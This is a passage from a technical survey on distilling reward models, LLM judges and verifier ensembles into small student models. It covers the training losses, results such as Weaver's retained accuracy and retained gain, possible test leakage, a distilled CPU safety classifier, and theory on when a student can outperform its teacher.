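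The teacher then scores the correction. When it scored both answers from scratch, it often gave them the same or nearly the same score. So the team showed it the rejected answer's earlier score and the conversation in which it had made the correction, and asked for a new score on the same scale. With Qwen3 14B as teacher, this raised the student's RewardBench accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. The new scores may be too high, since the teacher is grading its own correction after explaining why the correction is better. The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 3 points, although thresholds from 1 to 4 all gave between 79.0% and 80.2%.

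The other technique, language-modelling regularisation, tries to stop the student from forgetting what it knew about language. *RM-Distiller* keeps the student's next-token output layer during training and has the student also learn to produce the teacher's own answers, $y_T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_T^t \mid x, y_T^{<t}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

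$L$ is the length of the teacher's answer in tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. GPT-4o does not give access to its full probabilities, so the team set $\beta$ to zero for that teacher. None of this adds computation when the finished student is used, because it still outputs one score in one pass.

The team added the parts one at a time. With GPT-4o as teacher, the results were:

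| Student | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 70.3% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| Score differences instead | 72.7% | 90.9% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| With contrastive rewriting | 76.8% | 79.8% | 61.8% | 34.6% |
| With language-modelling regularisation | 79.5% | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% |

On RewardBench, the full method closed about three-quarters of the gap between the preference-only student and GPT-4o. Contrastive rewriting raised accuracy on hard items more than any other step, but it lowered accuracy on easy items by 11 points and made no difference on normal ones. So with this teacher, rewriting made the student rely less on style without making it better at judging content. Regularisation raised accuracy on normal items by 3 points. With Qwen3 14B as teacher, accuracy on normal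 items rose at every step, from 60.7% to 66.3%, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.2%.

These gains warrant some caution. Contrastive rewriting adds new pairs to the original ones, so the student also sees more data, though that alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because RMBoost, in which the teacher improves or degrades its own answers, scored only 67.3% with GPT-4o. The regularisation also needs careful tuning. A weight of 0.2 gave 79.5%, but 0.3 gave 76.0%, worse than no regularisation. The team reports this tuning on the same benchmarks as its main results, which may inflate the final figures.

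The RewardBench average also overstates how closely the student matches its teacher. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, the full student scored 51.1% and GPT-4o scored 70.7%. On reasoning questions, the student led 87.4% to 75.1%.

Improving the training pairs can matter as much as improving the targets. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used existing pairs with high-quality preference labels. A student trained on these with the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 43.2% on RM-Bench's hard items, and *RM-Distiller* scored 42.0%. *RM-Distiller* still scored much higher on RewardBench, with 83.6% against 73.8%.

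The team ran several more tests of the students trained without existing labels:

- **Less data.** With only 1,000 instructions, *RM-Distiller* scored 76.1% on RewardBench and the preference-only student 50.3%.
- **Arabic.** After training on 10,000 Arabic instructions with Qwen3 14B as teacher, the *RM-Distiller* student scored 85.4% on Arabic preferences. The preference-only student scored 72.2%, and the best of five larger general-purpose reward models 83.2%.
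- **Following instructions.** On IFBench, which tests whether a reward model notices violated constraints, *RM-Distiller* scored 57.9%, the preference-only student 50.2% and GPT-4o 50.8%.
- **Known biases.** On EvalBiasBench, the scores were 57.5%, 30.0% and 70.0% in the same order. On the items about length, *RM-Distiller* still got only 17.7% right, against 44.1% for GPT-4o.
- **Training a policy.** Llama 3 8B improved more when trained against *RM-Distiller*. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, was 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than with the preference-only student.

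GPT-4o was both the student's teacher and the judge in the AlpacaEval test, so that result may partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences. In a separate test, five human experts rated customer-service replies from 1 to 5. The policy trained against *RM-Distiller* averaged 3.5, and the one trained against the preference-only student averaged 3.4.

### A distribution over scores

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 can give a probability to each score. *JudgeMoE* (2026) sets out two ways to turn this distribution into one number. The hard score is the most likely score, and the soft score is the average weighted by probability:

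$$\hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \arg\max_s p(s) \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 10% chance of being a 3, 60% of being a 4 and 30% of being a 5. For another answer the figures are 40%, 50% and 10%. Both have a hard score of 4, but their soft scores are 4.2 and 3.7. Even the soft score leaves something out, because an answer that is certainly a 4 gets the same soft score as one that is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. To keep all of this, the student can learn the teacher's whole distribution $q_T$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

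$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_s q_T(s)\,\log\frac{q_T(s)}{q_S(s)}$$

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, used this loss for a model that scores computer-generated images. Their teacher has 27 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning about an image and then gives a distribution over scores for qualities such as realism. The student has 9 billion parameters and learns to predict that final distribution directly, without writing any reasoning. The team measured how often each model ranked two images for the same prompt in the same order as human annotators:

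| Model | Agreement with annotators | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | 89.6% | Reasoning, then score |
| 9B student, teacher's score distribution | 88.6% | 1 |
| 9B model taught to reason from human scores | 84.0% | About 750 |
| 9B student, teacher's reasoning | 83.1% | About 750 |
| 9B model trained on human scores, no reasoning | 74.6% | 1 |

The student nearly matched its teacher and did much better than a model of the same size trained directly on human scores. It seems that a small model can learn the result of long reasoning without learning to do the reasoning. It is less clear how much the distribution contributed, because Jin and colleagues did not train a student on the teacher's single best score. They did find that reward models learned better when trained with the soft score rather than a score written as text. Scores of 3.8 and 4.2 may both be written as "4",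 which loses a difference that training could have used.

Because the student's soft score changes smoothly with the image, developers can also use its gradient to adjust an image generator. Jin and colleagues did this and asked annotators to compare images generated before and after the adjustment for 400 prompts. The share who preferred the new images was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the old ones.

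### A score for each criterion

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, built a system called VeriFine to judge the reasoning of self-driving cars and robots. For driving, the teacher, Claude Opus 5, checks five things:

- whether the proposed action matches the instruction
- whether the action is safe
- whether the reasoning describes what the cameras show
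- whether it covers everything relevant
- whether it correctly explains why the scene calls for the action

Each gets a yes or no. A student with 2 billion parameters learns to predict all five at once, using the average cross-entropy over the $n$ criteria:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{criteria}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

Here $y_k$ is the teacher's label for criterion $k$ and $p_k$ is the student's probability of a yes. A fixed formula then combines the five results into one score:

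$$s = 0.6A + 0.4C$$

$C$ is the average of the three reasoning criteria. $A$ is the average of the two action criteria, or 0 if the action does not match the instruction.

Separate scores show differences that the total does not. An unsafe action that matches the instruction, with perfect reasoning, gets 0.70, while a safe, matching action that meets only one of the three reasoning criteria gets 0.73. A developer would want to fix safety in the first case and reasoning in the second. With separate scores, developers can also change the weights in the formula without retraining the student.

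The VeriFine team compared four kinds of output from the same student model, after pretraining it on driving data. It measured how well each one's scores correlated with human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| Output | Correlation with human scores | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, then a score | 0.76 | 2.40 |
| Score written as text | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Overall score from a classification layer | 0.81 | 0.08 |
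| Five criteria from a classification layer | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 20.92 |

The main benefit of predicting five criteria instead of one overall score is the extra detail. Predicting all five took no longer, but it wasn't clearly more accurate. The correlation was slightly higher, while the average error was also higher, at 0.17 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The student was about 34 times faster when it predicted the criteria directly than when it wrote out its reasoning first. It was also about 300 times faster than the teacher, but that comparison is less fair because the student ran on the team's own Nvidia H100 chips and the teacher ran on a remote service.

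### The teacher's written reasoning

To learn the teacher's reasoning, the student trains on it as ordinary text. If $c_1, \dots, c_L$ are the tokens of the explanation and the verdict that follows, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})$$

Training the student to predict written explanations keeps information that the other targets discard. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that training that rewards only a judge's final verdict does not use any written explanations in the data.

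A small student may not write good explanations. Zhou and colleagues tested two methods that use critiques from GPT-4o as the teacher. In SynRM, the teacher writes a critique of each answer, and the student reads it before giving a score. This student scored 75.4% on RewardBench, 5.1 points above a student trained only on preferences, but it needs a new critique from the teacher for every answer it scores, which loses much of the benefit of distillation. In CLoud, the student learns to write the critiques itself, and it scored only 64.2%. With Qwen3 14B as the teacher, SynRM scored 78.0% and CLoud 68.1%.

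*Z-Reward* and VeriFine also got better results from students that scored directly than from students that reasoned first. Jin and colleagues suggest that their 9B student could not find strong lines of reasoning on its own, which limited how much the teacher's feedback on its reasoning could help. However, both teams tested their students on examples similar to the training data. Written reasoning could still be worth the extra computation on unfamiliar inputs, where reward models that generate text tend to do better.

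### Soft labels, hard labels and calibration

Whatever the target, the developer can usually train the student on either hard labels, such as "correct", or soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to hard labels makes the student overconfident, but sampling the labels from those probabilities can avoid this. Suppose a teacher gives each of 100 similar answers a 70% chance of being correct. With sampling, about 70 answers are labeled "correct" and 30 "incorrect", so the student still learns to predict about 70%. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampled hard labels and soft labels have the same optimum with unlimited data. With limited data, soft labels have an advantage because they give the student the full probability for every example.

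A soft label is only as accurate as the confidence estimate used to make it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had GPT-5-nano score texts for qualities such as politeness and state its confidence. They turned each reply into a soft label over 10 or 11 score classes. If the model stated 80% confidence, they gave its chosen class 0.8 and split the remaining 0.2 among the others. They then trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on these labels.

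On average across nine datasets, GPT-5-nano's confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the BERT student. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the confidence, was 0.376 for GPT-5-nano and 0.248 for the student. Wang, Deng and Yang suggest that the student averages out some of the noise in the teacher's stated confidence. However, they did not train a BERT student on hard labels, so the improvement may come partly from using a trained classifier at all.

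A gap of 23 points is still large. With 1,000 gold labels per dataset, a simple correction to GPT-5-nano's own confidence reduced the gap to about 2 points and the Brier score to 0.161. But the correction made the model's confidence nearly the same for every text, so it was of little use for finding the texts the model scored wrongly.

Mixing hard and soft labels can work better than either alone when the student has to write text. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues trained small language models with a weighted sum of the two losses:

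$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

The soft loss uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the hard loss uses one token that the teacher generated. In one paper, a 3B student distilled from a 7B model averaged 52.5% on four benchmarks with hard labels, 51.9% with soft labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture of the two. The paper's best method, which also modified the hard loss, reached 55.2%.

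Adding hard labels helped even though it made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text. It helped because a student in use has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. At some points, a single wrong token, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, ruins everything after it. Hard labels make the student less likely to pick a risky token at these points. Where several words would do, such as "great" or "excellent", soft labels preserve the alternatives.

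This argument applies to student judges that write out their reasoning, but not to those that output a score in one pass, which never build on their own earlier output. For one-pass students, the main reason to mix in hard labels is to include gold labels, which can correct the teacher's mistakes.

### Averaging the models instead

There is also a way to get one reward model from several without training a student at all. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and then averaged their parameters. If the $M$ models have parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, the combined model has

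$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models needs no pseudo-labels and produces a model that is the same size as one of the originals and takes the same compute to run. Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

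Averaging the models' parameters works here because all the models start from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning leaves them similar enough that their averages are also good models. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks would normally produce a useless model, since the same parameter can have a different function in each. Later work has used the same idea. *Merge and Guide* (2025) averaged models that predict how well an unfinished text will score, and the merged model performed almost as well as the ensemble in most of the paper's tests. *UMM-RM* (2025) expanded one reward model into several specialised parts and then merged them back into one, aiming to make it harder to exploit.

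The models' common starting point is also the main limitation, because averaging their parameters, like averaging their scores, cannot remove errors they all share. *Helping or Herding?* noted that researchers had tried weight averaging only on models that shared pretraining. For models with different starting points, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that match up their internal units before merging them. Weaver's 33 verifiers differ in size and architecture, so there is no simple way to average their parameters, and a developer who wants one small model from them has to distil it.

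## How much of the ensemble's accuracy does a small student keep?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled Weaver, their ensemble of 33 reward models and judges, into one model with 396 million parameters. They report that this student keeps 98.2% of the ensemble's accuracy and cuts the compute for verification by 99.97%. However, the student keeps a smaller share of the improvement that the ensemble brings, and the percentage saved is smaller once you include the compute for generating the answers.

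The student starts from ModernBERT-Large, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. The team trained it on Weaver's probabilities for Llama 3.3 70B's answers, then checked whether the answer it scored highest for each question matched the known final answer. This measures accuracy against gold labels, not fidelity to Weaver. The test is forgiving because a student can misjudge most of the answers and still succeed if it ranks a correct one first.

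### Retained accuracy and retained gain

The 98% figure is the student's accuracy divided by the ensemble's. But Llama's first answer is often right without any verifier, and this figure gives the student credit for those questions too. **Retained gain** leaves them out by counting only the improvement over a baseline:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}} \qquad \text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{teacher}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

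With the first answer as the baseline, the results on the four benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | First answer | Student | Ensemble | Retained accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 98% | 95% |
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 98% | 87% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 98% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 97% | 88% |
| Average | 68.4% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 98% | 90% |

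Retained accuracy is almost the same everywhere, while retained gain varies by ten points. On MMLU College, always taking the first answer, without a verifier, would retain 87% of the ensemble's accuracy but none of its gain.

The first answer is also a rather weak baseline for someone who has already generated 100 answers, because majority voting needs no verifier either and averages 72.2%. The student keeps 88% of the ensemble's gain over majority voting on average, and 81% on MATH500.

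Other students also have a higher retained accuracy than retained gain. *RM-Distiller*'s student has a retained accuracy of 96% on RewardBench, where it closed about three-quarters of the gap to GPT-4o. Jin and colleagues' image-scoring student has a retained accuracy of 99% and a retained gain of 93%, with the same-sized model trained on human scores as the baseline.

Retained gain also has a weakness, because it depends on the difference between two measured accuracies. The Weaver paper reports the ensemble's accuracy on GPQA Diamond as 73.2% in its distillation results and 72.1% in its main results. Using the lower figure raises the student's retained gain from 95% to 99%.

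The headline figure for retained accuracy also varies. In *Weaver*, a blog post about the project, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen (2025) give it as "up to 98.7%". A workshop abstract by Saad-Falcon and colleagues also gives 98.7%, but it lists the full ensemble's average as 86.2%, while the paper lists 87.7%. The student doesn't reach 98.7% on any of the four benchmarks in the table above. That figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the experiments.

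### How much training data the student needs

All the student results so far come from training on 80% of each benchmark. The team also trained students on smaller shares:

| Share used for training | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.6% | 78.4% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 46.8% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 72.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 87.6% | 76.8% | 35% |
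| 50% | 63.1% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 67% |
| 80% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.8% | 90% |
| Ensemble | 73.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 100% |

With 5% of the data, the student is no better than taking the first answer, and on GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro it is very slightly worse. Its retained accuracy still averages 78%, so a figure that high doesn't show that the student helps.

The students improve steadily with more data, and going from 50% to 80% of each benchmark still adds 4.5 points on average. On MATH500, 20% of the data was enough for only 38% of the gain, even though it contains 10,000 scored answers (each of the 500 questions has 100). If those answers came from just 100 questions, the student probably needed more varied questions rather than more scored answers.

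Teacher quality matters more as the training data grows. For comparison, the team distilled a plain average of verifier scores into the same kind of student. On GPQA Diamond, the plain average scores 66.2%, 7 points below Weaver. The two students were half a point apart when trained on 5% of the data, but Weaver's student led by 9 points at 80%. It scored 71.8%, which was also higher than the plain average of the full ensemble. On MMLU College, the plain average scored slightly higher than Weaver, at 95.1% against 94.9%, and its student also scored slightly higher than Weaver's student.

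Students of the plain average also kept less of their teacher's gain, 84% on average compared with 90%.

### Did the student see the test questions?

The team trained and evaluated the student on an 80:20 split, but the paper doesn't specify whether they split the questions or the question–answer pairs. If they split the questions, the test questions weren't in the student's training data. If they split the pairs, the training data included about 80 answers to each test question, along with Weaver's scores. The student could then have learned that answers ending in 6 get high scores on the problem about Beth's cookies, and picked a correct answer without being able to check any arithmetic.

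When the same team tuned its judges' prompts, it grouped the data by question before splitting it, to prevent this kind of leakage. The paper does not mention this step for distillation.

A student that relied on such leakage would have little practical value, because the ensemble would have to score 80 answers to each new question before the student could score the remaining 20. The student would reduce the ensemble's work by about 20%.

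It is also unclear which questions the reported accuracies cover. The held-out fifth of MATH500 is 100 questions, so a single run on it can only give a whole percentage. The reported 91.4% must be an average of several runs or include questions outside that fifth. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind Weaver, published an evaluation command with the MATH500 student, but it does not settle this. The command loads a part of the dataset called "data" without selecting any held-out questions, though it may only be a usage example. The released model may also differ from the one in the paper. Hazy Research's *Weaver Distilled for MATH500* lists 35 verifiers and a scoring head with several layers, while the paper has 33 verifiers and a single layer.

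This could make a large difference. Suppose the scores cover all the questions in each benchmark, and the student does exactly as well as the ensemble on the 80% it trained on. Its accuracy on the rest would then have to be:

| Benchmark | Reported accuracy | Implied accuracy on unseen questions | Implied retained gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.8% | 66.2% | 77% |
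| MATH500 | 91.4% | 83.4% | 35% |
| MMLU College | 93.1% | 85.9% | 27% |
| MMLU Pro | 87.8% | 78.2% | 41% |

The average retained gain rises roughly in line with the share of data used for training. This would happen if the student were partly memorising questions that also appear in the test, but an ordinary learning curve can look much the same, and the paper does not establish that memorisation occurred.

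If the team held out whole questions and scored only those, the results are fairer but noisy. One run on 100 questions has a margin of error of five or six points, and the student trails the ensemble by only 2 points on MATH500. The ensemble's scores on three of the four benchmarks are also identical to its scores on the full benchmarks, so the student and the ensemble may have been scored on different sets of questions.

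A small student can probably learn most of what Weaver adds on questions from a benchmark it has trained on. Figures of 98%, or even 90%, make the share it keeps on new questions from the same benchmark look more certain than it is.

### Why the saving is both 99.97% and 97%

The paper reports that the student saves 99.97% of the compute used for verification. One of its charts shows a saving of 97.3% because it also includes the compute that Llama uses to generate the 100 answers, which is the same whichever verifier scores them.

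The paper's text mixes the compute used by the student with the compute used to generate the answers. It reports 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for the ensemble and 1.01 for the student, where an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. That is a 97% reduction, but the same passage gives it as 99.97%. The 1.01 makes sense if about 1.00 of it is generation. The paper also says that the student adds 0.57% to the compute needed to generate the answers. This is about what one would expect, since compute per token is roughly proportional to model size and the student's 396 million parameters are 0.57% of Llama's 70 billion. On that basis, the student itself uses around 0.006 exaFLOPs, or 99.98% less than the ensemble.

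For GPQA Diamond, the options then look like this, with the generation costs inferred from those figures:

| Method | Approximate exaFLOPs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.01 | 42.9% |
| 100 answers, majority voting | 1.00 | 47.4% |
| 100 answers, student | 1.01 | 71.8% |
| 100 answers, ensemble | 35 | 73.2% |

When 100 answers are already being generated, the student adds almost no compute and improves accuracy by 24 points over majority voting. Replacing the student with the ensemble adds another 1.4 points but takes about 35 times the total compute. The student doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate the answers, so going from one answer to 100 still takes a hundred times as much generation compute.

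Saad-Falcon and colleagues also note that the student runs on one GPU, while each 70B verifier needs a machine with eight.

None of these figures include the compute used to make the training labels. To label 80% of MATH500, the 33 verifiers each score 40,000 answers, which takes 1.32 million evaluations. Each new question that the student handles saves nearly as much compute as the ensemble spent on one training question, so the savings match the compute spent on labels after about 400 new questions, not counting the compute for training the student. A service with steady traffic would easily reach that number, but distillation would not be worthwhile for a benchmark that someone plans to run once.

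### A safety classifier tested on gold labels

A safety classifier is a useful comparison because its developers kept the test labels separate from the teacher. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta model that flags harmful prompts, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The labels cover seven categories, including physical harm, self-harm and illicit acts. The team trained six students on these labels. Most of the students are small enough to answer within 30 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

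The test set has 6,361 prompts with labels that do not come from the teacher. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that belong in a category) with recall $R$ (the share of the category's prompts that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The team averaged this over the seven categories. They also counted false alarms on 600 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones.

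| Model | Parameters | F1, standard prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% |
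| Word-frequency model | n/a | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The three largest students are statistically indistinguishable from the teacher on adversarial prompts and keep about 90% of its F1 score on standard prompts. MiniLM is more than 300 times smaller than the teacher, but its false alarms are four times as common as the teacher's. The adversarial set contains no harmless prompts, so false alarms don't lower a student's score on it.

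Qwen2.5 is the only student that raises as few false alarms as the teacher. Its apparent advantage, 23 false alarms against 29, is well within the margin of error.

Retained gain is nearly useless here because the teacher barely beats the natural baseline, a word-frequency model that scores prompts by the words and character sequences in them. On standard prompts the baseline trails the teacher by 0.027, which is less than the uncertainty in either score, so dividing by that difference gives a meaningless number. The baseline also scores higher than all the neural students, which makes their retained gain negative. Retained gain is informative for Weaver because the ensemble improves so much on the first answer.

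When the models are scored only on whether they block a prompt, Llama Guard catches 73.6% of the harmful ones, Qwen2.5 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%.

Weighting the training examples by category had a large effect on these results. About 68% of the training prompts are safe and only about 1,300 concern self-harm, so a student can get a low loss by rarely flagging anything. To counter this, Cruz Filho and colleagues gave more weight to examples of rarer categories. Without the weighting, TextCNN's F1 score on standard prompts fell from 0.422 to 0.251 and its F1 score for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. It also raised fewer false alarms, because it flagged less of everything. They tested this on one small student with one random seed, but the drop is much larger than the usual sampling error.

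### Why the teacher cannot label the test

Testing the students against Llama Guard's labels on some held-out part of the 97,000 prompts would have measured only their fidelity to the teacher, though it would have been easier. The teacher itself would have scored 100% by definition. Llama Guard missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts in the gold test set. If it had labelled that set itself, all 1,520 would count as safe.

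When a student is scored against its teacher's labels, it loses marks for catching harmful prompts that the teacher missed, and it would get full marks if it missed all the same ones. DistilBERT blocked 4,442 harmful prompts and its teacher, Llama Guard, blocked 4,241, so DistilBERT must have caught at least 201 that Llama Guard missed. All of these would be scored as false alarms against Llama Guard's labels.

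Adding more test prompts would give a more precise estimate of how often the student agrees with the teacher, but the answer key would still contain the teacher's mistakes.

The team found some of these mistakes because it knew where the training prompts came from; comparing a student with its teacher could not have revealed them. One source contained only synthetic personal information, which Llama Guard often failed to flag, so the team added the right category to all 1,711 of its prompts. Two other sources contained only harmful requests, but Llama Guard had marked about 240 of them as safe.

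Gold labels can reveal a teacher's errors, but they have problems too. Cruz Filho and colleagues produced theirs by mapping the categories of existing benchmarks onto seven of their own, and they did not measure how well the resulting labels match human judgement. They also chose Llama Guard as the teacher partly because it did best on this same gold benchmark, which may slightly favour it in the comparison with its students.

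Agreement with the teacher is still worth measuring because, with yes-or-no verdicts, it limits how far the student's accuracy can be from the teacher's. If a student agrees with its teacher on 97% of a large unlabelled set, its accuracy on that set is within 3 points of the teacher's. If the teacher is 80% accurate on a random sample with gold labels, the student's accuracy on the full set is between 77% and 83%, give or take the sampling error. Without gold labels, 97% agreement is compatible with almost any accuracy.

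## Why does a student sometimes beat its teacher and sometimes fall short?

A student learns only from its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, yet it can end up more accurate than the teacher. This happens when the teacher's mistakes are scattered among similar inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. When the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of input, the student learns them.

### Ten groups of similar answers

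Suppose 1,000 answers fall into ten groups of 100. The answers in each group resemble each other and are either all correct or all incorrect. Suppose also that the student treats similar answers alike, so it gives every answer in a group the verdict the teacher gave most often in that group.

| Teacher's mistakes | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, scattered at random | 90% | 100% | 90% |
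| 100, filling one group | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 60, all in one group | 94% | 90% | 96% |

If a teacher labels ten groups of 100 answers and gets 100 labels wrong, the student's accuracy depends on where the mistakes fall. In this example, all answers in a group have the same correct label, and the student learns the most common label in each group. If the mistakes are scattered, each group has about 10 wrong labels and 90 correct ones, so the student learns the correct label. If the mistakes fill one group, the student copies all 100. The student can also do worse than the teacher within a group. When the teacher gets 60 of the group's answers wrong, the student gets all 100 wrong.

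A student that memorised every label would copy the teacher's scattered mistakes as well as its concentrated ones. Errors that all members of an ensemble share, such as overrating long answers, are usually concentrated.

The example also relies on similar answers deserving the same verdict. In the cookie problem, a solution with "8 × 12 = 96" looks almost the same as one with "8 × 12 = 86". A student that groups them together will get one wrong, however good its teacher is.

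### When theory guarantees a correction

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this argument. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes can turn both into the same thing. Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of inputs with true label $i$ that fall in a set $V$, and let $\mathcal{N}(V)$ be the neighbourhood of $V$. The data expands by a factor $c$ if every sufficiently small set satisfies

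$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\ 1\}$$

In the scattered case above, the neighbourhood of the 10 mistakes in a group is the whole group of 100, so the factor is 100 / 10 = 10. When mistakes fill a group, they have no neighbours outside it, so the factor is 1.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The teacher is wrong on less than a third of the inputs in each class.
- Sets up to the size of the teacher's mistakes expand by a factor of more than 3.
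- Small changes to an input rarely change its true label. The exceptions make up at most a share $\mu$ of inputs.
- Training penalises the student both for disagreeing with the teacher and for giving neighbours different labels, and it finds the best student under that objective.

The basic distillation loss has no penalty for treating neighbours differently, so a developer would have to add one. Under these assumptions,

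$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{teacher's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

If $c = 6$, $\mu = 0$ and the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the student's error is at most 4%. If $\mu$ is 1% instead, the limit rises to 6.4%.

The proof is easiest to follow when $\mu$ is zero and the student always labels neighbours alike. If the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes, it must also mislabel their neighbours, many of which the teacher got right. Once the repeated mistakes cover more than 2% of inputs (the teacher's 10% divided by $c - 1$), the student loses more agreement with the teacher on the neighbours than it gains on the mistakes. A student that minimises the loss therefore repeats mistakes on at most 2% of inputs. The same limit applies to new mistakes on inputs that the teacher got right, so the total is at most 4%.

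Real students seldom treat all neighbours alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the theory to students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. The simpler form of their bound, for inputs with one true label, is

$$e \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

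Here $e$ is the student's error, $d$ is how often it disagrees with the teacher, $\alpha$ is the teacher's error, and $\rho$ is the share of inputs that the student labels differently from a neighbouring input. $c$ measures how far the correctly labelled inputs reach into the mislabelled ones, and is close to 1 when they reach nearly all of them. If $\rho$ is zero and $d$ equals $\alpha$, the bound guarantees an improvement on the teacher only when $c$ is above two-thirds.

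Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used sentence representations from a pretrained model. The table gives the student's highest error in five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
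|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of its teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than its teacher on positive ones, where expansion was weaker. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the teacher could not label.

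Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could match this teacher exactly by looking for the same two words, and would then correct none of the teacher's errors. Their student had also learned from pretraining which sentences have similar meanings. A pretrained verifier student has the same advantage, as long as the similarities it learned fit the task.

### How one network can hold what an ensemble knows

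A student distilled from an ensemble is a single model that has to match the combined output of many. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how this is possible when the ensemble's members differ only in their random seeds. The explanation assumes that most inputs have several features, any one of which is enough to classify the input. For example, a wrong maths solution might contain both a misread quantity and an implausible result.

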